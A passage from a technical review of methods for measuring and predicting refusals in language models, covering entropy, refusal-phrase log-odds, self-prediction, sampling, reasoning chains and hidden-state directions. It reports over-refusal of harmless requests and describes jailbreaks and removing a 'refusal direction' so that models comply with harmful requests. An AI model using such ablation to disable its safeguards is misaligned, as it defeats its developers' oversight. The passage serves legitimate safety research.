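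Differences between the prompts could explain the gap. Shen and colleagues sorted the responses by outcome, so the harmful ones come from successful jailbreaks, and those prompts may be unusual in ways that raise entropy whether the model refuses or complies. Their training method offers some evidence against this. It samples several responses to the same prompt and rewards those with lower average entropy, without using safety labels. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B resisted 99.1% of jailbreaks, up from 84.3%. If refusals and harmful answers to the same prompt had similar entropies, the reward should not have increased refusals so much.

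Length is a less likely explanation. Harmful answers may be longer, and an average over a long reply could include more high-entropy passages. But Shen and colleagues also compared the responses position by position, and the safe ones had lower entropy from the start.

The remaining explanation is stock phrasing, which is close to the one the researchers give. Safety training teaches a model to refuse in a limited number of ways, so probability concentrates on a few templates. In the responses they studied, words that describe a risk had the lowest entropy, and words that signal willingness to help had the highest. They conclude that models "intrinsically 'know' when to refuse", but the templates would produce low entropy without any such knowledge. The comparison also lacks a group of helpful answers to harmless requests, which might have high entropy too because there are many good ways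 to write them.

### Safety refusals and answers to harmless requests

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tests the stock phrasing directly. Kim and Kim fine-tuned the base versions of four models, which had no prior instruction training, each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. In one condition, the response to a harmful request began with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide assistance with that" and then explained the reason. In the other, they deleted the stock sentence and kept the explanation, so the reply to a request for ways to make counterfeit money would start by stating that counterfeiting is illegal.

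They measured the entropy of the first token on 250 prompts from each of several datasets. The values below are averages in nats.

| Model | Harmful requests, stock sentence | Harmless requests, stock sentence | Harmful requests, explanation only | Harmless requests, explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
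| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

With the stock sentence, harmful requests produced far lower entropy than harmless ones. Without it, harmful requests produced higher entropy in all four models. In both conditions, the models complied with at most 6% of the harmful requests on two standard test sets, so the direction of the entropy gap depended on how they had learned to word a refusal. Someone who had learned from the first set of models that low entropy signals a refusal would mistake refusals for ordinary answers in the second set, and ordinary answers for refusals.

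This comparison also rules out the other explanations fairly well. Both conditions used the same test prompts, so differences between prompts can't explain the reversal. The length of a reply can't inflate the entropy of its first token, though the training responses did differ in length, averaging 457 characters with the stock sentence and 361 without it. Kim and Kim also tested versions with explanations cut to one sentence, with 15 different refusal sentences, and with "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, but they used these to study mistaken refusals and did not report entropy. Measuring entropy on those models would show whether any fixed opening has the same effect as an apology.

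Low entropy didn't mean that a refusal was justified either, because a confident refusal can evidently rest on a single alarming word. Kim and Kim also tested harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. After training with the stock sentence, Llama complied with only 39% of one set of these requests, and its first-token entropy on that set was 0.25. After training on explanations alone, it complied with 71%, and the entropy was 0.84. To see which words in the prompt mattered, Kim and Kim blanked out one token at a time and recorded how the entropy changed. They checked the results for 79 of these prompts by hand and found that risky-sounding words had driven the entropy in 48 cases with the stock sentence and in none without it.

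The reversal could affect the training method in *Safety Instincts*, which rewards low entropy and works because low-entropy responses to harmful prompts tend to be refusals. In a model that explains its refusals in varied words, that reward might favour responses other than refusals. This is a guess, since Kim and Kim measured only the first token and the reward averages over the whole response.

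### "I don't know" and correct answers

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) use token entropy to identify questions that a model cannot answer, with an AUROC of 0.757. They list models trained to say "I don't know" among the method's failure modes, and write that these knowledge refusals are "entropically indistinguishable from confident correct answers". They give no figures for this claim in their discussion of failure modes, so it is a plausible warning rather than a measurement, and readers cannot check it for the effects of length or wording.

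The type of question probably explains why Kim and Kim, by contrast, found much lower entropy in stock refusals than in answers to harmless requests. Their harmless requests came from a set of general instructions, many of which allow dozens of good opening words, while a question about the capital of France allows only a few. When the correct answer is short and well known, the model's probabilities can be as concentrated as they are on a stock refusal.

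How much would this hurt a detector? Because AUROC compares random pairs of cases, it can be split by type of positive case. Here the positives are the unanswerable questions. Suppose that a model now refuses a share f of them, and that the refusals have the same entropies as its replies to answerable questions. For those cases the detector is guessing, so

AUROC = (1 − f) · 0.757 + f · 0.5

if the entropies of all the other replies stay the same. With f at one half, the AUROC falls to about 0.63.

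The overlap Mason and Anand describe doesn't support their conclusion that entropy becomes worse at detecting dishonesty as models become more honest. An honest refusal and a correct answer are both honest, so a detector of fabrications should flag neither and doesn't need to distinguish them. The overlap does prevent us from using entropy to identify which questions the model couldn't answer. Fabrications would become harder to detect if training removed mostly the hesitant ones and left the confident ones, but that would be a separate effect requiring its own evidence.

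### Admitted ignorance and fabrications

For honesty, the most important comparison is between a model that admits it doesn't know and one that makes something up. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The model answered 235 correctly, answered 402 incorrectly and refused 147. All 147 were knowledge refusals to questions about events after the model's supposed training cutoff, and most began with a formula such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

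Kazei used the average log-probability of the tokens in each reply, which was strongly and negatively correlated with average entropy. Correct replies averaged −0.10 and all others −0.15 (probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.86 per token), and the two groups overlapped heavily. The five most confident wrong answers averaged −0.04 or −0.05 each, and the five most confident refusals ranged from −0.04 to −0.06, all close to a probability of 0.95 per token.

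Those ten replies show that a refusal and a fabrication can look equally confident, but not that the two groups have the same distribution, because Kazei picked the replies for their high confidence and gives no separate average for refusals. Some of the labels are also debatable. One of the five refusals stated that there was no US Treasury Secretary as of January 2025, which is as much a false claim as an admission of ignorance. A second, stricter grader, an AI system with web search, classed 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers.

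The hidden states separated the groups much better. Kazei recorded them at the last position of the prompt, before the model began its reply, and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. At layer 14, the refusals, correct answers and wrong answers were mixed together. By layer 28, the final layer, the refusals formed a distinct cluster, although the plotting method did not use the labels. A probe on layer 28 distinguished refusals from wrong answers with 89.4% accuracy.

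Some of that accuracy could come from the questions, since nearly every question about a recent event named a year. Kazei therefore trained classifiers on the question alone, and the best reached 82.0%. On questions about events after the cutoff, where every refusal occurred, the probe reached 87.0% and the best question-only classifier reached 77.4%. So the hidden state contained information about the coming refusal that these classifiers did not extract from the question. With the stricter grader's labels, the probe's lead over a classifier based on the question's words shrank from 7.7 points to 3.9.

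The lead over the best question-only classifier was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. Llama refused 475 of the 487 recent questions that it failed to answer correctly, leaving only 12 fabrications to compare.

The layer-28 hidden states in this analysis are the normalised ones just before the logits, so the first token's full log-probabilities contain, in principle, the same information. The analysis compares a detailed view of the first token with an average over the whole reply, and only the average fails. It therefore doesn't show that hidden states reveal something that log-probabilities miss.

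Kazei's other results fit this interpretation. When Kazei passed the probe's direction through the final matrix, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of the word "as". In a sample of 60 questions, all 30 refusals began with a token from a short list of typical openings, such as "As" and "There", compared with 3 of the 30 wrong answers. An outsider with a list of the top 20 tokens could probably have separated many of the refusals from the wrong answers too, at least for this model and this stock phrase. The cluster at layer 28 may therefore reflect a shared opening more than a general representation of ignorance.

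A reply can also open like a refusal and then answer the question. Kazei pushed the hidden states of 30 questions with wrong answers along the refusal direction. When the push was nearly as long as the hidden state, 97% of the replies opened like a refusal, but only 30% were refusals. The rest went on to give an answer, as in "As of 2024, the winner was...". Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its hidden states, also produced refusals about a third of the time.

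The probability of a particular phrase can carry information about a model's knowledge that entropy discards. In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images to admit ignorance, then measured the log-probability of "I don't know." after each question. The average per token was −0.63 for questions the model couldn't answer and −0.76 for questions it could, so the phrase was somewhat more likely where it was appropriate. They don't report how much the two sets of values overlap, and a smaller gap (−0.80 and −0.88) existed before the training.

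### Neurons that change entropy but not the ranking

The same most likely reply can also come with different entropies, because some parts of a model change how concentrated the probabilities are but hardly affect which token is most likely. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how "entropy neurons" do this. A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward layer that adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how strongly it fires. Entropy neurons are in the last layer and add long vectors, but in directions that barely affect the output of the final matrix W.

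They work through the normalisation step. Write the last hidden state as h = u + n, where u is the part that affects the logits and n is the part in the ignored directions, so that Wn ≈ 0. The model rescales h to a standard length before multiplying by W. Leaving out constants, the logits are

z = W u / √(|u|² + |n|²)

An entropy neuron makes n longer. The numerator stays the same, but the denominator grows, so every logit shrinks by the same factor. Raising the temperature has the same effect. If n grows from zero to √3 times the length of u, the denominator doubles, and logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5. The entropy rises from 0.52 to 0.91 nats, while the tokens keep the same ranking.

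If those tokens are "Sorry", "Sure" and "The", a model that always picks the most likely token refuses in both cases. If it samples instead, its probability of picking "Sure" rises from 0.11 to 0.23. Log-probabilities can show that the logits have shrunk, since the gaps between the tokens' log-probabilities all shrink in the same proportion, but not whether an entropy neuron caused it, because a temperature setting would leave the same pattern.

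To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons in GPT-2 Small at their average activity and measured the effect on the model's prediction error. They then repeated this with the normalisation's scaling factor held constant. Holding it constant substantially reduced the effect of six entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Much of the entropy neurons' influence had therefore come through the rescaling. They found similar neurons in several other models, the largest of which was Llama 2 7B.

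The ignored directions help explain why Carlini and colleagues' estimate of GPT-2 Small's width came out slightly too low. Stolfo and colleagues found that the final matrix's response drops almost to zero for roughly the last dozen of the 768 directions, which are the ones the entropy neurons use. An outsider therefore can't see what these neurons write and can see only how it changes the scale of everything else.

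Stolfo and colleagues studied entropy neurons on ordinary web text and repeated sequences, but not on refusals. In the cases they studied, the neurons raised entropy and so reduced the loss from confident mistakes. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama and Mistral models before and after post-training to test whether it makes models more confident by changing these neurons. They found largely the same entropy neurons in both versions and concluded that these neurons could not account for the difference in confidence. Post-training did change the refusal direction.

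The overlap makes it unlikely that the entropy neurons were extensively rewired, but the same neurons could fire more or less strongly on a particular kind of prompt. Switching them off during refusals, before and after post-training, would be a more direct test. Kim and Kim's experiment suggests a simpler explanation for the low entropy of stock refusals. Training on hundreds of replies with the same opening may directly raise the logits of those opening words.

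## Refusal-phrase probability, before and after reasoning

Entropy ignores which token has which probability, and the simplest repair is to keep the labels. A researcher lists the tokens that usually open a model's refusals, such as "I" (for "I cannot") or "As" (for "As an AI"), and adds up their probabilities at the first position of the reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, define a score that several later studies have adopted. For a set R of refusal tokens,

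P(R) = Σ pₜ, for all t in R

log-odds = ln P(R) − ln(1 − P(R))

The log-odds are 0 when refusal openings have a total probability of one half. They also separate probabilities that look alike near 0 or 1. For example, raising the probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 increases the log-odds by 4.6.

Suppose two models receive the same request, and each gives "Here" a probability of 0.6 as the first word. Both models answer under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. But the first gives its refusal token a probability of 0.03 (log-odds of about −3.5), and the second gives it 0.30 (about −0.8). At a sampling temperature of 1, the first would open with a refusal about 3 times in 100, and the second about 30 times. The second model's refusal token would overtake "Here" if its logit rose by about 0.7, while the first model's would have to rise by about 3.0. *Steering to Say No* (2026)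 uses the log-odds score on models that answer questions about images because a yes-or-no refusal rate doesn't capture changes in tendency that leave the reply the same.

A score below 0 doesn't guarantee an answer under greedy decoding. If "I" has a probability of 0.30 and five answer openings have 0.14 each, the model picks "I", even though the log-odds are −0.8.

### What the phrases miss

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) checked how well a reply's first token identifies refusals. They asked two models 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, eight or ten times each. In Llama 3.1 8B, "I" opened 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other replies. In Qwen3 8B, "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other replies.

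A refusal opening predicts a refusal less reliably than these figures suggest, because refusals were rare and even a small share of the other replies can add many false positives. Qwen3 refused 375 times in 29,344 replies. About 354 of those refusals began with a listed token, but so did about 232 other replies, so only 60% of the replies with a refusal opening were refusals. For Llama, which refused about 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 87%.

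Both kinds of error fit into one formula. Let s be the probability of a refusal opening, a the chance that such an opening leads to a refusal, and b the chance that any other opening does. The probability of a refusal is then

q = s·a + (1 − s)·b

With s = 0.30 and b close to 0, q is about 0.26 for Llama and 0.18 for Qwen3. The values of a are averages over many questions, so they may be wrong for any single question. Epifantsev and colleagues labelled the replies by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so they missed any refusals in unusual words, and the true b is probably higher than their counts suggest.

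Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used better labels. They generated Llama 3.2 3B's replies to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and had a language model and human reviewers classify each reply by its content. As a proxy for refusal, they used the log-probability of "I can't" at the start of the reply, summed over two kinds of apostrophe. This wording covered about 88% of the refusals, and the score reached an AUROC of 0.764 on a balanced sample.

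The missing 12% of refusals cannot alone explain an AUROC this low. If the score had ranked every covered refusal above every answer, and every other refusal below every answer, the AUROC would have been 0.88. So some covered refusals must have scored no higher than some answers.

Habibi and colleagues don't specify whether a reply had to open with "I can't" to count as a covered refusal. If not, a reply that discusses the topic before declining could be covered and still score low, because the phrase would have little probability at the first position.

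An answer that opens like a refusal can score high even if it then complies. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked it for a script to break into a chemical or biological facility. The model wrote that it could not provide one, then outlined the steps anyway. In the reverse case, a reply contains neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. They asked a Gemma model, altered in the same way, for a bomb tutorial, and it gave what looks like a recipe for bath bombs. No list of phrases would classify that reply correctly, and it isn't obvious that it should count as a refusal.

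Average scores can hide these errors. On 2,500 harmful prompts, the mean probability of "I can't" was 63.1%, close to the 62.7% of harmful prompts that the model refused in the labelled set. But if the phrase covers 88% of refusals, refusals should contribute only about 55 of the 63.1 points, so errors in opposite directions may be cancelling out.

Training can also change how well a phrase's probability tracks refusal. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, half of them refusals that began with "I can't provide this." The mean probability of "I can't" on harmful prompts rose by 35 points, to 98.3%. On a subset of 100 of those prompts, actual refusals, as classified by a judge model, rose by 23 points, from 74% to 97%. Some of the larger rise probably came from the model switching to the wording that the score measures. By contrast, Kim and Kim's models, which learned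 to refuse by explaining the reason, would score low while refusing almost everything.

Longer phrases avoid some false matches, since "I can't" is more specific than "I". *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds up the probabilities of whole phrases, including "Samahani", Swahili for "sorry". The sum favours short phrases, so the paper also reports the highest log-probability per token of any phrase on the list. This score is easier to compare across languages, but it is not a probability of refusing. The sum also counts replies that begin "I'm sorry, but" twice if the list contains both that phrase and "I'm sorry".

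### Scores without a phrase list

Researchers can also use a classifier to find the pattern. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) collected about 3,000 chats of four types, including harmful requests, ordinary requests and thank-you messages. They treated the first token's log-probabilities as a vector and classified each chat by its three nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 97.4% for GPT-4o and 97.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, although both interfaces returned only the top 20 tokens.

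Kainan and Zychlinski labelled the chats by the type of request, so a harmful request counted as a refusal even if the model complied. The accuracy therefore shows that the first token's log-probabilities distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, an easier task than predicting which harmful requests the model will refuse.

Some ordinary requests were exceptions and landed near the refusals because they lacked necessary material, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence supplied. A request for a Black Forest cake recipe also moved towards the refusals when the system prompt forbade the recipe. In these cases, the log-probabilities indicated that the model was about to decline, even though the requests were harmless.

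*Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes training a model to begin every reply with a special token that marks it as a refusal or an answer. The refusal token's probability serves as the score, and the developer can change how often the model refuses by moving a threshold on that probability. The score doesn't depend on how the model words a refusal, though the text after the token can still contradict it. The method needs the developer's cooperation, so it won't help an outsider who studies an existing model.

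### The same question in a different format

The score applies only to the prompt that produced it. Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form and added four possible answers to each. Without further instructions, "I", the start of a refusal, still had a probability of about 0.5. Telling the model to reply with only a letter cut this to about 0.05 (from about 0 to −2.9 in log-odds) and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75.

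The low score was accurate for that format, in which the model almost never refused, but it would be a badly wrong estimate of how often the model refuses when a user asks the question without answer options. Comparing only the probabilities of the four letters is even worse, because it leaves out the refusal token. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token methods like these heavily misrepresent what instruction-tuned models write, especially on sensitive topics where refusals are likely.

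Part of the drop may come from competition inside the model. Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads (units within the attention layers) that contributed most to the letters. In Llama, this raised the probability of "I" from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. The experiment did not restore refusals in Qwen3. Someone with access only to log-probabilities would see the refusal score fall in both models but could not tell what suppressed it.

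### Asking the model whether it will refuse

Phrase probability and the model's own prediction are two estimates of q, the chance that a model refuses a given prompt under given settings. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether they would refuse each of 300 requests. Each request came in three wordings. Gondil then made the same request in a fresh conversation and recorded what the model did.

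The analysis borrows from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two cases apart from a general leaning towards one answer. A hit is a refusal that the model predicted. A false alarm is a predicted refusal that turned out to be an answer. If z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

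A model with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 10% would have a d′ of 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. Its c would be −0.18, where a negative value means the model is biased towards predicting refusals.

All four models did well overall, with d′ between 2.40 and 3.51. How far a model leans toward predicting refusal also affects its accuracy. Llama had a d′ of 3.29 but predicted refusal so often that only 80.0% of its predictions were right, compared with 88.9% for GPT-5.2, which had the lowest d′.

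Predictions were much less accurate for requests that a model refused only some of the time. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 96% for requests it almost always answered or almost always refused, but 66% to 69% for those it refused only sometimes. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from at least 96% to about 78%. GPT-5.2's d′ fell from 1.78 on requests it almost always answered to 0.51 on those it refused occasionally.

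This drop is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems. Each request had three wordings, so a mixed request is normally one that the model refused once or twice. If the model refused one wording in three, it would be right 67% of the time by always predicting an answer. Even with an accurate estimate of its refusal rate, it could do better only by predicting which wording would trigger the refusal. Gondil similarly attributes the drop to variable behaviour. Three replies can only give refusal rates of 0, 33%, 67% or 100%, which also explains why Gondil found almost no requests with rates between 40% and 60%.

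The measured rates show that a researcher's labels are a poor guide to where models start refusing. Models refused only 0.3% of the requests that Gondil labelled borderline, but 57% of those labelled likely harmful. The models' stated confidence also gave little warning of their mistakes, as GPT-5.2 stated the highest level of confidence for 80% of its wrong predictions.

### Counting refusals in repeated samples

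The most direct way to estimate q is to sample many replies and count the refusals. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models 20 times each, at four temperatures. A judge model classified every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the overall result 92.5% of the time.

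The unstable prompts were concentrated in a few areas. In a closer look at Llama, Larsen found that 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the self-harm requests were. An average refusal rate or log-odds score would hide this.

Sampling also introduces errors in labeling the replies, which more samples would not remove. Two judge models agreed on 89.1% of labels, and changing the judge moved the share of unstable prompts for Llama from 32% to 27.3%. Even at a temperature of 0, where repeated replies should be identical apart from rounding, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts received different labels across five runs. Larsen traces some of these differences to the judge.

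| Estimate of q | Calls per prompt | Random error | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase probability | 1 | Very small | Refusals in other words, and answers that open like refusals |
| Repeated sampling | 20 in Larsen's study | Standard error of up to 0.11 with 20 replies | Mistakes by the judge |
| Self-prediction | 1 | Depends on how the model words its prediction | A leaning towards predicting refusals or answers |

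Phrase probability is most useful when q is small. With a refusal probability of 0.03, 54% of sets of 20 replies would contain no refusal, and rarer outcomes need far more samples. Sampling is still needed to learn what a phrase score means for a particular model. A sensible approach is to label a few hundred replies, use them to estimate a and b, and then apply the phrase score, which takes little compute, to many more prompts.

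### Averaging over chains of reasoning

All of this assumes that the reply starts with the model's first token. A reasoning model first writes a chain of reasoning, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, and then its answer.

An outsider can learn very little from the probability of refusal phrases before the reasoning begins. *First Token Matters* (2026) traced how typical openings ranked across the layers of a reasoning model. In the last layers, words such as "Okay" rose to the top and refusal words fell, whether or not the model eventually refused. The probability of a refusal phrase at this position would therefore be low in both cases.

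The natural alternative is to measure at the first token of the answer, after the chain. But this probability is conditional on the chain that the model happened to write. The overall probability of refusing is an average over every chain c that it could have written for the prompt x:

P(refuse | x) = Σ p(c | x) · P(refuse | x, c), for all c

Suppose that 30% of chains lead to a refusal and 70% to an answer, and that after each chain the model does what the chain points to with a probability of 0.999. The overall probability of refusing is

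0.3 × 0.999 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.3004

Any single call looks certain because its log-odds are either +6.9 or −6.9. None would return the log-odds of the overall probability, which are about −0.8.

One has to average the probabilities over many calls before converting to log-odds. Averaging the log-odds instead would give 0.3 × 6.9 − 0.7 × 6.9, or about −2.8, which corresponds to a refusal probability of only 0.06.

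Log-probabilities lose most of their advantage over text when the model reasons before answering. The outcome of one call has a variance of 0.3004 × 0.6996, or about 0.21, and only 0.001 of that arises after the reasoning chain is complete. Replacing "refused" or "answered" with the exact probability therefore removes less than half a percent of the variance, so someone using log-probabilities needs almost as many calls as someone reading the answers. Summing over every possible chain is impossible because there are far too many to list. A chain of 500 tokens with an average probability of 0.8 each has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁸.

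Skipping the chain doesn't solve the problem either. Kainan and Zychlinski gave two reasoning models an empty chain and classified their first answer tokens with 99.8% accuracy. But their test measures P(refuse | x, c) only for the empty chain, which is unusual, and the models may behave differently when they reason.

Real prompts can closely resemble the 30% example. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five reasoning chains for each of 2,446 prompts and five answers after each chain. They scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. For each prompt, they then compared the standard deviation of the scores across all 25 answers with the average standard deviation within a single chain.

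| Model | Spread across all answers | Spread within one chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this reduction could arise even if the chains made no difference. If one of the 25 answers complies by chance, the spread across all 25 is 0.196. The spread within each chain is 0.4 for the chain with that answer and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.08. This could account for much of the reduction in the first three models, but not for the 15-fold reduction in GPT-OSS-20B.

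Yamaguchi and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B which phrases or actions might unintentionally trigger feelings of self-harm, then sampled ten answers after each of five reasoning chains. The model fully complied in all ten answers after two of the chains and refused in all ten after the other three. The researchers selected prompts like this one because outcomes differed between chains, so most prompts vary less, but a single answer's log-probabilities would not show which prompts vary this much.

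### When the outcome settles

Yamaguchi and colleagues cut reasoning chains off after each sentence and had the model finish each one ten times to find where the outcome becomes fixed. On 32 divided prompts, the DeepSeek Llama model's outcome was usually fixed within the first few sentences, and often after the first. GPT-OSS-20B's outcome became fixed more gradually.

A small change in the first sentence of the reasoning chain can determine whether the model refuses. For a request about identity theft and stolen credit cards, the DeepSeek model complied almost every time when its chain began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft". It refused all 15 times when the chain began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". The same openings had broadly similar effects on a second model that had learned from the same teacher. In models like these,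 the log-probabilities of the chain's first sentence could be more useful than those of the answer, but only to someone who already knew which openings lead to refusal and which to compliance.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) seems to place the decision even earlier. It reports that the hidden state at the first token of the chain already encodes whether the model will refuse, and that predictions from this state closely match the final response. Both results can be true, because on many prompts every chain ends the same way, so an early prediction can be right every time. On the identity theft prompt, all five chains began with "Okay", so the hidden state at that token was the same in each. Two chains led to compliance and three to refusal, so a probe at that position could not have predicted all five outcomes and could at best have estimated how often the model refuses.

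For typical prompts, the hidden state at the start of the chain therefore contains information that a phrase score at the same position misses. That information may not be the model's decision, though. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a probe's refusal score through whole reasoning chains. In poorly aligned models, the score stayed high during the reasoning and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. The probe may have detected a representation of harm that didn't lead these models to refuse.

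A similar gap appears in the text itself. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that lacked a necessary fact. After reinforcement training to abstain, a Qwen3 reasoning model's chains identified the problem 77.8% of the time, but the model declined to answer only 63.6% of the time. These refusals concern missing knowledge rather than safety, but they show why reading the chain can't replace checking the answer. Chains that turn harmful are a better guide to the answer, because the answers after them tend to be harmful too, though *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), which reports this, finds such chains rare in current models.

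A drop in entropy during the chain of thought may be another sign that the outcome has settled. Kim and colleagues found self-questioning passages after such drops, and these passages were common in safe responses and nearly absent from unsafe ones. But entropy was almost the same before passages that leaned towards refusing (1.482) and before passages with harmful content (1.451), so a drop would not show which decision the model had made, even if it did mark a decision.

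Their safety-reminder defence gives mixed evidence about timing. It checks the entropy at the end of each line and adds a reminder if the value is below a threshold. On one set of harmful requests, this raised the share of safe responses from DeepSeek-R1 7B from 45.0% to 90.5%, so adding text at those points could still change the outcome. The result doesn't show whether the model would have changed course without the reminder. Testing that would require the kind of resampling that Yamaguchi and colleagues did, starting from the low-entropy points.

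## Harm judgments inside the model and the refusal decision

A low probability of refusal phrases doesn't show whether the model has represented the request as harmful. To find out, researchers look in the model's hidden states for one direction that tracks refusal and another that tracks harm, then test whether the two can vary independently.

### The refusal direction

The method comes from Arditi and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. It runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model and records each hidden state at a chosen layer and token, usually just before the reply. If h̄₁ is the average for the harmful requests and h̄₀ the average for the harmless ones, the refusal direction is

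r = (h̄₁ − h̄₀) / |h̄₁ − h̄₀|

Two interventions test whether this direction affects refusal:

removal: h′ = h − (h · r) r

addition: h′ = h + αr

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), r would be (1, 0). Removing r would turn a hidden state of (2.5, 4) into (0, 4), and adding r to the original state with α = 2 would give (4.5, 4). If removing r makes refusals rarer and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, while random directions do neither, r affects refusal.

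It may not be the only cause of refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a replication in which removing it cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

The difference between the two averages also can't show whether the direction represents harm, refusal or both, because a well-behaved model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some kinds concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others concerned requests that lacked necessary information, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

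Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, as if all the directions controlled a single quantity, and the main difference was in the style of the refusal. Strong steering may partly explain the similarity. For their main comparison, Joad and colleagues chose strengths that brought refusals of harmful prompts to at least 90%, and rates between 90% and 100% can't differ much.

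Removing the safety direction showed more of a difference. It nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories. Adding up the probabilities of refusal phrases would hide this distinction, although the separate probabilities of "I can't help with that" and "Could you clarify" might preserve some of it.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

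A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction to close the user's turn and open the model's. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden states at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the template.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares the model's hidden states for harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused with those for two reference groups, refused harmful requests and answered harmless requests. At the last instruction token, the answered harmful requests were closer to the harmful group, and the refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless group. At the last template token, the answered harmful requests were closer to the answered group, and the refused harmless requests were closer to the refused group. This suggests that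 the first position reflects harm and the second reflects the decision to refuse or answer. The paper acknowledges that the second position could also reflect a mistaken judgment of harm.

Zhao and colleagues therefore tried steering. They computed a harm direction at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, this direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction. They then described a request to the model and asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

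The unchanged "No" for the cake can't show that the model's harm judgment stayed the same, because the refusal direction apparently promotes words of refusal, including "No". In a second example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, the model normally answered "Certainly" to a request about making a bomb, but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". In the comments on the LessWrong version, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers agree that the direction may work in this shallow way. The experiment still shows that the two directions differ, because they pushed the answer to the cake question in opposite ways.

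Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the steering on other models. Steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. It reversed none in Llama in a stricter test that matched the harm direction's strength to that of a random direction.

The evidence from the exceptions also has a problem, because Zhao and colleagues labelled some requests as answered or refused using replies to an altered prompt format. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated this step in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* and found that refusals fell mostly because the replies became incoherent. For Llama 3 8B, the number of harmful requests counted as answered rose from 39 to 226, while the share of those replies that actually complied fell from 88% to 10%.

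### Requests on which models disagree

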